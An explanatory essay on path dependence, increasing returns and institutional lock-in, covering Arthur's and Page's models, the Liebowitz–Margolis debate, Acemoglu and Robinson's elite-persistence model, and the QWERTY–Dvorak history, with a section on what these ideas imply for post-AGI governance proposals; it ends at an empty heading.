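# Path dependence, increasing returns and institutional lock-in, and what they imply for ideas about post-AGI governance

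## What path dependence means

Path dependence is a term from economics and political science for processes in which early choices shape later ones, so that an arrangement can last long after the reasons for it have gone. A common example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which is 4 feet 8½ inches (1.435 metres) on more than half of the world's railway routes. The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces that gauge to the engineer George Stephenson, who knew it from primitive horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it when he built the first modern railways. Most engineers since then have preferred a broader gauge, but Stephenson's is still in use, even for passenger trains that run at 300 kilometres an hour.

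Stephenson's track width is still in use, though none of his original equipment is. Railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so each new piece has to fit the pieces already there. A new line also earns more if its trains can run onto its neighbours' track. Every railway therefore has its own reason to keep the common width, whether or not its managers think Stephenson chose well.

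### A broad claim and a narrow one

Social scientists use "path dependence" in two senses and often do not make clear which they mean. In the broad sense, which the historian William Sewell set out in 1996, what happens earlier affects what can happen later. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, objected that this may mean little more than that history matters. Pointing that out can still be useful. For example, a trade union that organises 40 percent of its potential members is in a very different position if it used to organise all of them than if it used to organise a tenth. But nothing in this example makes the union's path hard to leave.

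The broad sense also covers chains of events in which each step provokes the next, perhaps in the opposite direction, as when a crackdown sets off protests that bring down a government. The sociologist James Mahoney, quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), calls these reactive sequences. He counts them as path dependence, along with self-reinforcing sequences, in which a pattern forms and then reproduces itself. He also requires the initial events to be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions cannot explain them.

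Margaret Levi, a political scientist, gave a stricter definition in 1997, under which "the costs of reversal are very high" once a country has started down a track. She preferred the image of a tree to that of a path, because a climber can move from one branch to another but tends to follow the branch she began on. Pierson turned this into a claim about probabilities. Each step in one direction makes a further step in that direction more likely, because the benefits of the current option grow relative to those of the alternatives. Economists call this growth increasing returns.

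From here on, "path dependence" has this narrow sense, because the broad claim is true of nearly everything and no evidence could count against it. An investigator can test whether the narrow claim holds for a particular law or technology by looking for a switching cost (the expense and difficulty of moving to a rival) that rises over time. If the process goes far enough, it produces lock-in, which means that leaving has become so difficult or unlikely that the option persists even if a rival would be better. Lock-in need not be permanent. Pierson expects it to last until something erodes or overwhelms the mechanisms that sustain it.

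Path dependence is different from durability. A bridge may stand for 300 years because people still want to cross the river there, and they would rebuild it if it fell down. A better measure of path dependence is counterfactual persistence, which is how much adopting an arrangement earlier raises the chance that it exists later. A very old law can have counterfactual persistence close to zero if parliament would have passed it ten years later anyway.

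The other is inefficiency. Countries that drive on the right would find it expensive to switch sides, but nobody is worse off for driving on the right. The economic historian Paul David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, showed that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. His critics Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had already argued in 1995 that inefficiency matters only if it is remediable, meaning that people could foreseeably have avoided it or could now correct it with a net benefit. They expected this kind of inefficiency to be rare in markets. Remediability may be the right test for a policymaker deciding what to fix, but it is less useful for explaining why an arrangement persists.

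### What makes an option harder to leave

Most later writers use the list of four mechanisms from *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (Arthur 1994). The economist W. Brian Arthur had technologies in mind, but all four also occur in ordinary life.

Set-up costs are the large initial outlay that an option needs. Switching to a rival option requires a new outlay. A family with a gas boiler, pipes and radiators pays only for fuel each winter, but to heat the house another way, it would first have to buy and install a second system.

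Learning effects arise because people get better at what they do repeatedly. Someone with ten years' practice in one spreadsheet program will work faster in it than in a better program she opened this morning. The makers learn too, and improve the product as they keep producing it.

A coordination effect exists when an option is worth more to each user because others use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to someone whose friends don't have it, however well it works. The effect often works through supporting equipment, as when more cars lead to more filling stations, which make cars more useful.

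Adaptive expectations are similar to this but work through forecasts, so they can start before anyone has adopted anything. Keen parents choose the school they expect other keen parents to choose, and so fill it with their children. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, noted that a system could beat its rivals merely because buyers expected it to.

The remedy depends on which of the four is at work. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to the metric system. Switching costs were fairly low for each person, and the main difficulty was getting everybody to change at the same time, which a government with the power to set rules can do. He doubts that governments would generally manage a comparable change, or even want to try, where switching costs are high.

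### Persistence without increasing returns

An arrangement can also last without becoming more useful to the people who live with it. Sometimes a vested interest protects it, meaning a group that gains from it and has the means to defend it. Taxi owners who hold scarce licences, for example, will oppose new ones, and they may win every time even if the licence system gets no better for passengers. Political scientists speak of policy feedback when the policy itself created the group, as when a state pension creates pensioners who may vote to protect it. Increasing returns can still play a part. Pierson points out that people in authority may use their position to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so that a small advantage in power grows over time. He treats this as a source of path dependence separate from Arthur's four.

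Decision rules can also keep an arrangement in place, even if nobody defends it. If a club needs a two-thirds vote to amend its constitution, an amendment that only 60 percent of members support will fail. The European Union's unanimity requirements and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution work the same way on a larger scale. Their designers usually wanted to make change hard, either to constrain rivals who might take office later or to make their own promises believable.

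Arrangements can also persist through inattention. A gym membership renews for years because its owner never reads the bank statement. In politics, this kind of persistence depends on salience, the attention that an issue gets from the public and from political actors. Most voters take part only now and then, and elected officials have little reason to look at distant consequences until these become salient. Persistence through inattention looks solid but may be very weak, since it can end as soon as somebody notices. Persistence through coordination can survive being noticed. Every user of a messaging app can dislike it, know that the others dislike it too, and still be unable to leave on their own.

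### Why "sunk costs" is a misleading label

People often attribute lock-in to sunk costs, meaning that too much has gone into the old system to abandon it now. Pierson, in a footnote, calls the term intuitive but unfortunate. To an economist, a sunk cost is unrecoverable past spending, which a rational chooser ignores. Someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket is making a mistake. If lock-in were only this mistake, a clear explanation ought to cure it.

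Usually it is something else. Suppose a clinic spent €200,000 on a system for patient records five years ago, and a better system would save it €10,000 a year for the next ten years. The switch would cost €120,000 in new software, retraining and the transfer of old files. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of notes with a reading list, gives the condition in one line: changing pays only if the discounted value of the future gains exceeds the switching cost. For a yearly gain *g*, a discount rate *r*, a horizon of *T* years and a switching cost *K*, that is

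*g*/(1+*r*) + *g*/(1+*r*)² + … + *g*/(1+*r*)^*T* > *K*

At a discount rate of 5 percent, the left side comes to about €77,000, so the clinic should keep the old system. The original €200,000 does not enter the calculation directly, but it still affects the result. Part of it bought a staff who know the old system, and their still-useful knowledge is one reason *K* is so high. If the whole staff left and the clinic had to train new people on one system or the other, *K* would fall and the answer might change.

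So a past investment should affect the choice only if it still yields benefits. For example, Puffert explains that an owner may sensibly keep an obsolete machine because running it costs less than buying and running a new one. He regards this as the least interesting kind of path dependence, since it ends when the machine wears out.

Even specialists still use the label. In *Path Dependence, its critics, and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David attributed his colleagues' resistance to historical explanation to "sunk cost hysteresis" (hysteresis is an effect that remains after its cause has gone). Perhaps some of them were unwilling to give up on wasted effort. But an economist trained in standard methods can also keep writing good papers with them, in which case the training is still useful.

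### Where the idea came from

Economists knew about increasing returns long before they could analyse them well. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but economists could not determine from theory which firm that would be. Thorstein Veblen wrote in 1915 about Britain's undersized railway wagons and the penalties of having industrialised first.

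Arthur's answer was to treat the growth of a market as a process in time, subject to chance. His 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used a simple model to show that small events do not always average out and can settle which technology wins. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals turned the paper down over six years. It was published in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. By then David had made the idea famous with his 1985 account of the typewriter keyboard. David acknowledged a debt to Arthur in his opening footnote, and Liebowitz and Margolis later disputed his history of the keyboard.

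Douglass North, an economic historian, applied the argument to institutions in 1990. He argued that all four of Arthur's mechanisms apply to them, and most strongly to networks of interdependent institutions. He wanted to explain why poor economies do not copy the rules of rich ones. His answer was that people adapt to the rules they have, and where those rules reward piracy, they will invest in becoming good pirates. Ten years later, Pierson extended the argument to politics, which he thought was even more prone to increasing returns than markets are.

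### Ideas about governance after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people or better. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimated that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year or more, compared with about 4 percent for human researchers. It concluded that a century's worth of technological progress within a decade was more likely than not. Courts, parliaments and treaty conferences would not speed up to match. Post-AGI governance means the rules and institutions that people propose for such a world.

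One proposal in that paper is to give digital minds legal rights, such as the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. Another is to restrict claims on resources in space, perhaps only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Governments could also agree in advance on a trigger point for the start of the explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. The United States and China could promise now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. The reasoning is that either side would value a guaranteed 20 percent of the resources more than a 20 percent chance of all of them, and that the winner will no longer have this reason to share.

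Most of this is at an early stage. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) says the potential actions it suggests "aren't deeply vetted". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the philosopher Will MacAskill of Forethought called the current vision of a good society after AGI "a void".

Writers on AI also use "lock-in" in a stronger sense than economists do. In *Here Are The Pathways* it means that some feature of the world stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. *AGI and Lock-In* argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values for that long, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists institutions enforced by AGI among the developments that could have such lasting effects. The older theories of path dependence bear more directly on a separate question, which is whether proposals written today will last even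 until AGI exists.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives as one reason to start now that norms people set today could last into the explosion and beyond. Its example is the main treaty on outer space, which has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. But a treaty has signatories and an amendment procedure that make it hard to change, just as a keyboard layout has trained typists and a pension system has pensioners. A proposal about the rights of digital minds mostly just has readers, who can easily change their minds.

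But Pierson thought that ideas are path dependent too. People approach a complicated subject with a mental map of how it works, and they tend to filter out information that doesn't fit. A map takes effort to build, improves with use and is worth more when colleagues share it, so at least three of Arthur's mechanisms could apply. It is an empirical question which of the mechanisms carry over from keyboards and pensions to proposals that no institution has yet adopted, and how strongly.

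## What formal models of increasing returns show

### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of increasing returns is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw, much as each person who joins a telephone network gives others more reason to join.

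After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls. The number of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99, so 97 is as likely as 50. In 98 tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, the number of heads nearly always lies between 39 and 59.

A run of four draws shows where this comes from. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, compares two orders in which the draws can produce three reds and one black. If the three reds come first, the probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. If the black comes first, it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Each of the four possible orders has this probability, so the chance of three reds and one black is one in five. The chances of zero, one, two and four reds are also one in five each. With 98 draws, each possible number of reds has a 1 in 99 chance.

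If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the drawing goes on, red's share settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If the urn starts with 50 of each and follows the same rule, red's long-run share ends up between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100. The range is narrower because a chance draw has less influence when the urn already holds many balls. At any moment, the best forecast of red's long-run share is its current share. With two balls in the urn, the first draw moves that forecast from 50 percent to 67 or 33. With 100, it moves the forecast by half a percentage point.

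An early draw matters because it affects the odds of so many later draws. The ball it adds to the urn counts no more than any other, since, as Page points out, the odds of the next draw depend only on how many balls of each colour there are, not on the order in which they arrived.

The basic urn also never reaches lock-in, since both colours keep turning up. One colour takes over only if the feedback is stronger than proportional. Suppose the chance of adding a ball of each colour is proportional to the square of the number already there. With 60 red and 40 black, the chance of adding red is 3,600 out of 5,200, or 69 percent, so red's share tends to grow. In a passage quoted in Lewin's *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001), David compared the keyboard market to an urn of this stronger kind, with "unbounded increasing returns", in which one colour's share goes to 100 percent.

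### Arthur's two technologies

In his 1983 paper, Arthur replaced the balls of the urn model with rational adopters. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each chooses whichever technology has the higher payoff at that time and keeps it. Half of them, the R types, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S types, prefer B. Adopters cannot wait, and no one owns either technology. Later adoptions do not affect the payoff of anyone who has already chosen.

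If *n* people have already adopted A and *m* have adopted B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R type (*a* > *b*) | *a* + *rn* | *b* + *rm* |
| S type (*d* > *c*) | *c* + *sn* | *d* + *sm* |

Each earlier adopter of an option adds *r* to its value for an R type and *s* for an S type, and under increasing returns both are positive. An S type will choose A over B once A's lead, *n* − *m*, exceeds (*d* − *c*)/*s*, and an R type will choose B over A once B's lead, *m* − *n*, exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

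Suppose that each type gets 10 from its favourite technology and 7 from the other when nobody has adopted either, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its payoff. If A leads by three, an S type is indifferent, and we assume she chooses B. If A leads by four, for example by 9 to 5, an S type gets 16 from A and 15 from B, so she chooses A, although she would have preferred B in an empty market. R types choose A as well, so its lead can only grow. Either technology locks in once it leads by four.

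Arthur then imagines an observer who knows every payoff but not the order in which the two types will arrive. To this observer, each arrival is like a coin toss. An R type raises the lead by one and an S type lowers it by one, until the lead reaches +4 or −4. This is a random walk with absorbing barriers. If the lead is *x*, the next adopter makes it *x* + 1 or *x* − 1 with equal chances, and the average of the two squares is *x*² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by one per adoption on average. The square is 16 at lock-in, so lock-in takes 16 adoptions on average.

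The number of adoptions before lock-in varies widely around the average. In one run out of eight, the first four adopters are all of the same type, and lock-in happens immediately. In about one run out of twenty, it still hasn't happened after 40 adoptions. The average also rises quickly as the feedback gets weaker. Puffert's *Path Dependence* sets out a version in which each type prefers its favourite by 2 units and each earlier adopter adds only a tenth of a unit. The lead then has to reach 21, which takes 441 adoptions on average.

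The barriers can be at different distances. Suppose that R types prefer A by 6, while S types still prefer B by only 3. B now needs a lead of seven to win over the R types, and A still needs a lead of four to win over the S types. Because the coin is fair, the average lead stays at zero, so if *p* is A's chance of winning, 4*p* must equal 7(1 − *p*). That makes *p* 7/11, or 64 percent. The R types' stronger preference improves A's chances, but B still wins more than a third of the time.

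### Four properties

Arthur concluded that choice under increasing returns has four properties that it need not have otherwise. One is unpredictability: an observer can be sure that one technology will take the whole market, but in the symmetrical case, even someone who knows everybody's tastes and payoffs can predict the winner no better than a coin toss.

The outcome is also non-ergodic, which means that early accidents do not average out. If four R types arrive before four S types, all eight adopt A, but if the S types arrive first, all eight adopt B. Under constant returns, earlier adoptions add nothing to a technology's value, so R types always choose A and S types always choose B. After 10,000 adoptions the typical lead is only about 100, so each technology has very nearly half the market. Under diminishing returns, the market tends even more strongly towards an even split. Hydroelectric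 power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites fill up. If A gets far enough ahead in such a market, both types choose B, and the lead shrinks.

The third property is inflexibility. When A leads by four, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough to bring the next S type back to B. When A leads by 50, the subsidy has to exceed 47, and the amount needed keeps growing with each later adopter. A subsidy to the losing technology therefore has no effect if it is small, but can drive out the winner if it is large enough. Arthur thought that timing was therefore crucial, and that a government that wanted a particular outcome should intervene at the outset. But that is also when it knows least about what the two technologies will eventually be worth. He gives the controversy over solar energy subsidies as an example.

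Finally, the outcome may be inefficient. Arthur's best-known example, which Puffert reproduces, has only one type of adopter. Technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. Each newcomer correctly chooses A, because it offers them the higher payoff when they arrive. A hundred adopters get about 1,495 in total, but they would have got about 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

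These results require more than a positive *r* and *s*. If learning stops bringing improvements, so that earlier adopters can add at most 2 units in total, they can never outweigh a preference of 3, and both technologies survive. Arthur noted that the market can stay divided when returns level off in this way. He left out adaptive expectations, which he thought would probably make the market less stable.

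### Who would leave the gain on the table?

Liebowitz and Margolis accepted the arithmetic of the last example but asked, in effect, why nobody does anything when B is worth 390 more than A to a hundred people.

Suppose a company owns B. Puffert reports the argument that it could sell B below cost at first and raise the price later. In the example, the company must offer the first buyer a discount of 6, the next a little less, and so on until B has 20 users and is worth as much as an untried A. The discounts total about 63. To the ninety-first buyer, B is worth 31 and A would be worth only 10, so by then the company can charge up to 21 extra. Investors would lend the money for the early discounts. Buyers might also talk to each other and agree on B.

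Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence, which a couple's choice of town can illustrate. In the first degree, early choices have lasting effects but leave no one worse off. The couple picks one of two equally pleasant towns, makes friends there, and stays. In the second degree, the outcome is regrettable, but no one could have known better at the time, or fixing it would cost more than it is worth. The town loses its main employer ten years later, and selling the house would cost the couple more than they would gain by moving. In the third degree, the loss is remediable. The newspaper had reported the planned closure before the couple bought their house, or the gains from moving now would easily exceed the cost, but they stay.

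Margolis and Liebowitz counted only third-degree path dependence as a failure, and they expected it to be rare in markets because somebody could profit from correcting it. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they said that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but that less is known about what happens outside markets.

The argument is strong when somebody can foresee the better outcome and somebody can collect the gain. Foresight is often missing with new products. In Arthur's example, B's payoff does not catch up with A's until the thirtieth adoption, and by then the market may have settled. Puffert notes that David had already suggested in 1987 that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the different paths are worth. In that case the loss is second-degree.

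Often, nobody owns the better option either. A company with a patent on B can recover the cost of its discounts, but the inventor of a better spelling system cannot charge everyone who later finds it easier to read, and those who write a better law usually cannot charge the people it benefits. For related reasons, Pierson thought the remedy would work less well in politics.

The three degrees of path dependence also don't account for who gains and who loses. In the symmetrical version of Arthur's model, adopters as a whole do about equally well whether A or B wins. But if A wins, every later S type gets 3 less than she would have got from an equally popular B. Puffert similarly points out that when firms compete to set a standard, only the winner earns the profits.

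### David's answer

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) answered the critics with some heat. One of them, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard, if one existed. David thought the question circular, since it amounts to arguing that markets cannot fail because markets would correct any failure. An insurance company cannot change what next year's typists have learned, so it may be right to keep the old keyboard even if a different one would be better for everybody.

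McCloskey also wanted proof that the losses were large. David replied that the critics had no right to assume they were small. The theorems on the efficiency of competitive markets do not apply where there are strong coordination or learning effects. He argued that once an investigator has shown such effects, the burden of proof falls on those who think the outcome was efficient.

He is right about the theorems. But without them, there is no presumption that a market's outcome is good or bad, so anyone who claims that a particular standard is harmful or harmless needs evidence.

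David's remaining objections do not depend on who bears the burden of proof. One repeats his point that path dependence need not involve inefficiency. Another is that judging a path only by where it ends is misleading, because people patch a bad system along the way, and the patches cost money even if the final result works well. His example was the millennium bug, which arose because old software stored years as two digits. At any given time, it was cheaper for a firm to put off the problem than to start again. Repairs worldwide were eventually expected to cost about $300 billion. McCloskey considered this small on a global scale, but David pointed out that it was about as much as all foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade.

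David also said a historian would have to show that several paths were open at some moment, each stable enough that people who took it would probably not have drifted back to a common outcome. The historian would also have to show that whatever decided between the paths had little to do with the consequences that interest us now.

### Page's result

In 2006, Page used variants of the urn model to prove that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. He called a process equilibrium-dependent if its long-run pattern depends on what happened earlier.

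An urn with four kinds of ball shows that path dependence doesn't require increasing returns to any single kind. Page uses colours, but the balls could stand for cars, filling stations, trams and tram stops, with one of each at the start. Each ball drawn is returned to the urn along with one of its partner's kind, so drawing a car adds a filling station and drawing a filling station adds a car. Trams and tram stops are paired in the same way. Drawing a car makes another car less likely, since the share of cars falls from one in four to one in five. But if we count cars and filling stations together as road transport, every draw of either adds one to that group, and we have Pólya's urn again. The town may end up mostly with roads or mostly with trams, depending on the early draws. The path is reinforced because the things in each pair support each other, which is close to what North and Pierson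 believed about institutions.

Increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence. In another of Page's urns, drawing either colour raises the chance of drawing it again, so both have increasing returns. But each brown draw adds a batch of brown balls that gets bigger over time, while a maroon draw adds just one ball of each colour. Someone eventually draws a brown ball, and brown's share then goes to 100 percent in the long run, whatever happened at the start. If one option's feedback is much stronger than its rival's, history makes no difference to the result.

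Page thinks economists have paid too much attention to the benefits that one adoption brings to the next, and too little to the harm it does to rivals. In one of his examples, a salesman offers people two kinds of typewriter, and each kind becomes more valuable as more people own it. If people are willing to buy both, everyone eventually owns both, whichever kind sold well first. Early sales have a lasting effect only if buying one typewriter makes the other less attractive. Arthur's model implicitly assumes this, because each adopter can have only one machine. The assumption does not always hold in ordinary life. Someone can keep two messaging apps on the same phone, for example, so a new one can spread without anybody giving up the old one. But limited money, space, time and attention often force a choice, and Page regards such constraints as a main source of path dependence.

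Page also uses a standard result called the ergodic theorem. If a process has finitely many possible states, its rules do not change, and it can get from any state to any other by some route, however unlikely, then the long-run frequency of each state is the same wherever the process began. Anyone who claims that an early event had permanent effects must therefore say which of these conditions fails. It is often hard to show that no route back exists.

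### Persistence through vested interests alone

In the models so far, people keep an option because it suits them, given what others have done. By contrast, *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) describes a society where most people would be better off without the existing arrangement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) counts it among the papers explaining how institutions persist and change, work for which Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year's Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson. Their puzzle, set out in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, is how economic institutions can persist even when political ones change. After the Civil War, for example, large landowners in the US South kept their plantations and cheap labour, although slavery had ended and the former slaves had gained the vote.

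The model has a small elite and a much larger number of citizens. In each period, whichever group has more power chooses between a free labour market and a repressive one, and decides whether the next period will be democratic. Suppose there are 10 landowners and 1,000 workers, and each worker produces goods worth 10. In a free market, competition between landowners drives wages up to 10 and profits down to zero. Suppose repression wastes a tenth of the output and workers keep 60 percent of the rest. Each worker then gets 5.40, and each landowner gets 360.

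So each worker loses 4.60 through repression, and each landowner gains 360. This difference is why only the elite invests in power in the model. A worker who gives up a day's wages to fight for free labour bears the whole cost but gets a tiny part of the benefit. Landowners can spend money on bribes, influence over political parties, or armed men. The workers' power comes from their numbers, and it varies at random because nobody can tell when they will manage to organise. Democracy adds a fixed amount to it.

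Now suppose that the country becomes democratic. The landowners still gain as much from winning, and influence still costs the same. In both regimes they spend until one more euro would raise their expected gain by exactly one euro, and they reach that point at the same net advantage over the workers. If democracy gives the workers an advantage of *η*, each euro buys *φ* units of power, and there are *M* landowners, then each landowner spends *η*/(*φM*) more than before. With *η* = 50, *φ* = 1 and *M* = 10, that is 5 euros more each. The extra spending fully offsets the workers' advantage, so repression is exactly as likely as it was without democracy.

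The reform's effect is fully cancelled only if money buys as much influence in a democracy as elsewhere and the cost of influence rises in proportion to the amount bought. If money buys less influence in a democracy, the citizens win more often there, though still less often than the reform alone would suggest.

A moderate increase in the citizens' democratic advantage can make repression more likely. In the special case, this happens because the increase makes democracy worse for the elite, which then spends much more to avoid it. If the advantage is large enough, however, the elite may stop trying to prevent democracy, which can then become permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a version in which a constitution is harder to overturn than a labour law. Under some further assumptions, democracy may then last a long time while the elite gets the labour laws it wants more often than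 it would without democracy. Reform works better when it also reduces what the elite gains from control or how much power its money buys, for example by preventing local violence.

In the special case of this model, the chance of repression next year is the same whether or not there is repression today, so the counterfactual persistence of repression is zero. Repression keeps coming back because the landowners are still there and still want it.

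Where money works less well in a democracy, the past has some effect, but it fades. If the elite wins 80 percent of the time when the year begins under its rule and 60 percent when it begins under democracy, its chances from those two starting points are 76 and 72 percent after two years, and 75.2 and 74.4 percent after three. The ergodic theorem applies because there are only two states and the society can always move between them. Vested interests can therefore make an arrangement very common for a very long time without making it path dependent in the narrow sense. In this model the landowners remain the same people whatever happens. To get path dependence from vested interests, a modeller would have to let the arrangement change who is powerful, as policy feedback does.

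### What a model can establish

Before Arthur, an economist could argue that a technology that won in a free market must have been the best available. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that this conclusion holds only under certain conditions. One consistent model in which an inferior technology wins is enough to prove that such an outcome is possible, and later research on the history of keyboards cannot refute that.

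Models also show which conditions a result depends on, so an investigator knows what to look for. In Arthur's model, these include whether the benefit from earlier adopters outweighs people's own preferences, whether a person can use both options at once, and whether anybody owns the better one. In models of vested interests, the result depends on how much the group stands to lose and whether money still buys influence after a reform. Small changes to such assumptions can reverse the result. Economists have used related models to explain how a group can settle on a false belief, which also depends heavily on whether people look at the evidence or only at each other.

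These results don't establish how often lock-in happens. Lewin, who largely sides with Liebowitz and Margolis, points out that infinitely many economic models are possible, that many of them exhibit lock-in, and that the important question is which ones fit reality. Arthur ended his 1983 paper with a similar point, leaving it to empirical work to determine whether his results applied to any part of the actual economy.

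Arthur and Page accept the same mathematics but draw different conclusions about why petrol cars beat their early rivals. Arthur thought that petrol won because one or two designs happened to be better than the steam cars of 1896 to 1898, and that steam might have been preferable if engineers had developed it properly. Page thinks that petrol would have won almost every time, even if history were rerun a million times, because most Americans lived in the country and a farmer could carry petrol home in a can. They agree that all the rival engines had increasing returns, but disagree about how good the losing engines would have become if more people had bought them.

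## Histories of keyboards, railway gauges and other technologies

Typewriters are the most famous real market that may fit Arthur's model. The top row of letters on a modern keyboard begins with QWERTY, as it did on an 1873 typewriter, although computer engineering doesn't require that order.

### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter in which each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper. Typebars that moved in quick succession tended to jam, and because the typist could not see the printing point, she might discover only later that she had typed a string of identical letters. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, partly by rearranging the keys to reduce jams. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and made the last few changes to the keyboard.

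The machine sold badly at first. David estimates that only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon offered designs that had no typebars and so did not need Sholes's arrangement. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR. Those ten letters can spell more than 70 percent of English words.

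David thinks that touch typing made QWERTY the standard. Touch typing spread from the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. A touch typist memorises one layout, so as more offices bought QWERTY machines, students had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy the machines. This is a coordination effect, and the typists' learning made it stronger. By the 1890s manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits. The manufacturers therefore adapted, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

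An employer could have retrained its typists later, but it would have lost the money it spent on any who left for another firm. David pointed out that the wartime US Navy, not an ordinary business, ran the retraining experiment.

David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He thought a better one was the layout that August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, designed with William Dealey in the early 1930s. Parkinson (1972), in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, explains that this layout puts the vowels under the left hand and the most common consonants under the right, so that the hands tend to alternate, and that 70 percent of the typing falls on the row where the fingers rest. David's main evidence that it was better was the Navy's finding that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

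### The Navy's typists and Strong's

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. They summarised their case six years later in *Typing Errors*, an article for Reason magazine. They could not find the Navy report in the Library of Congress, the National Archives or the Navy's own library, and eventually got a copy from Dvorak International.

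In 1944, the Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen 75 percent, from 32 to 56 net words a minute. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent.

Liebowitz and Margolis objected that nobody knows how the Navy chose either group. The Dvorak typists had above-average dexterity but typed far below the Navy's standard, so they had a lot of room to improve. The Navy's report gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY typists. The researchers also measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, but compared the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, because three of its typists had begun with a net score of zero. Averaging the early tests hid much of the initial improvement, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculated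 that this alone cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half.

Dvorak also stood to gain from the result because he held the patent. During the war he was a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading specialist in time and motion studies. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself. Parkinson, who supported the new keyboard, attributes the experiment only to a group of management engineers in the Navy Department, and the report does not name its authors. But the scoring would make the comparison unreliable whoever ran it.

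Strong ran the other main test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956) compared ten typists who moved to the Dvorak layout with ten of matched skill who stayed with QWERTY. The Dvorak group needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. The QWERTY group started a parallel course only after that, and from then on they improved faster than the Dvorak group. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining, and recommended giving typists more practice on the keyboard they already knew.

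Liebowitz and Margolis also found two later trials. The 52-hour figure in the table comes from Bigler (2003), in *The Dvorak Keyboard*, and the other figures come from the Reason article.

| Trial | Retrained on Dvorak | Comparison group | Result on Dvorak |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 | 18 | Old speed after 52 hours, 75 percent faster after 83 |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 | 10 | Old speed after more than 100 hours |
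| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 | None | 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Not reported | None | 97.6 percent of old speed after 100 hours |

In three of the four trials, typists needed about 100 hours to regain their old speed. The Navy's typists may have recovered sooner partly because they had less speed to lose. Strong's trial had the best controls, but it was small, and its typists already knew QWERTY, so it provides little evidence about how beginners would do.

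Even if the Navy's figure were right, it would weaken David's explanation. If retraining pays for itself in ten days, the typist has to stay only two more weeks, so the employer's fear of losing her can't explain why hardly anyone tried it. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated an annual return of about 2,200 percent and doubted that firms with large typing pools would have turned that down. Parkinson answers that firms didn't know about it because the manufacturers never advertised the new layout. That may be true, but then the obstacle would be inattention rather than the cost of switching.

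### Was the layout an accident?

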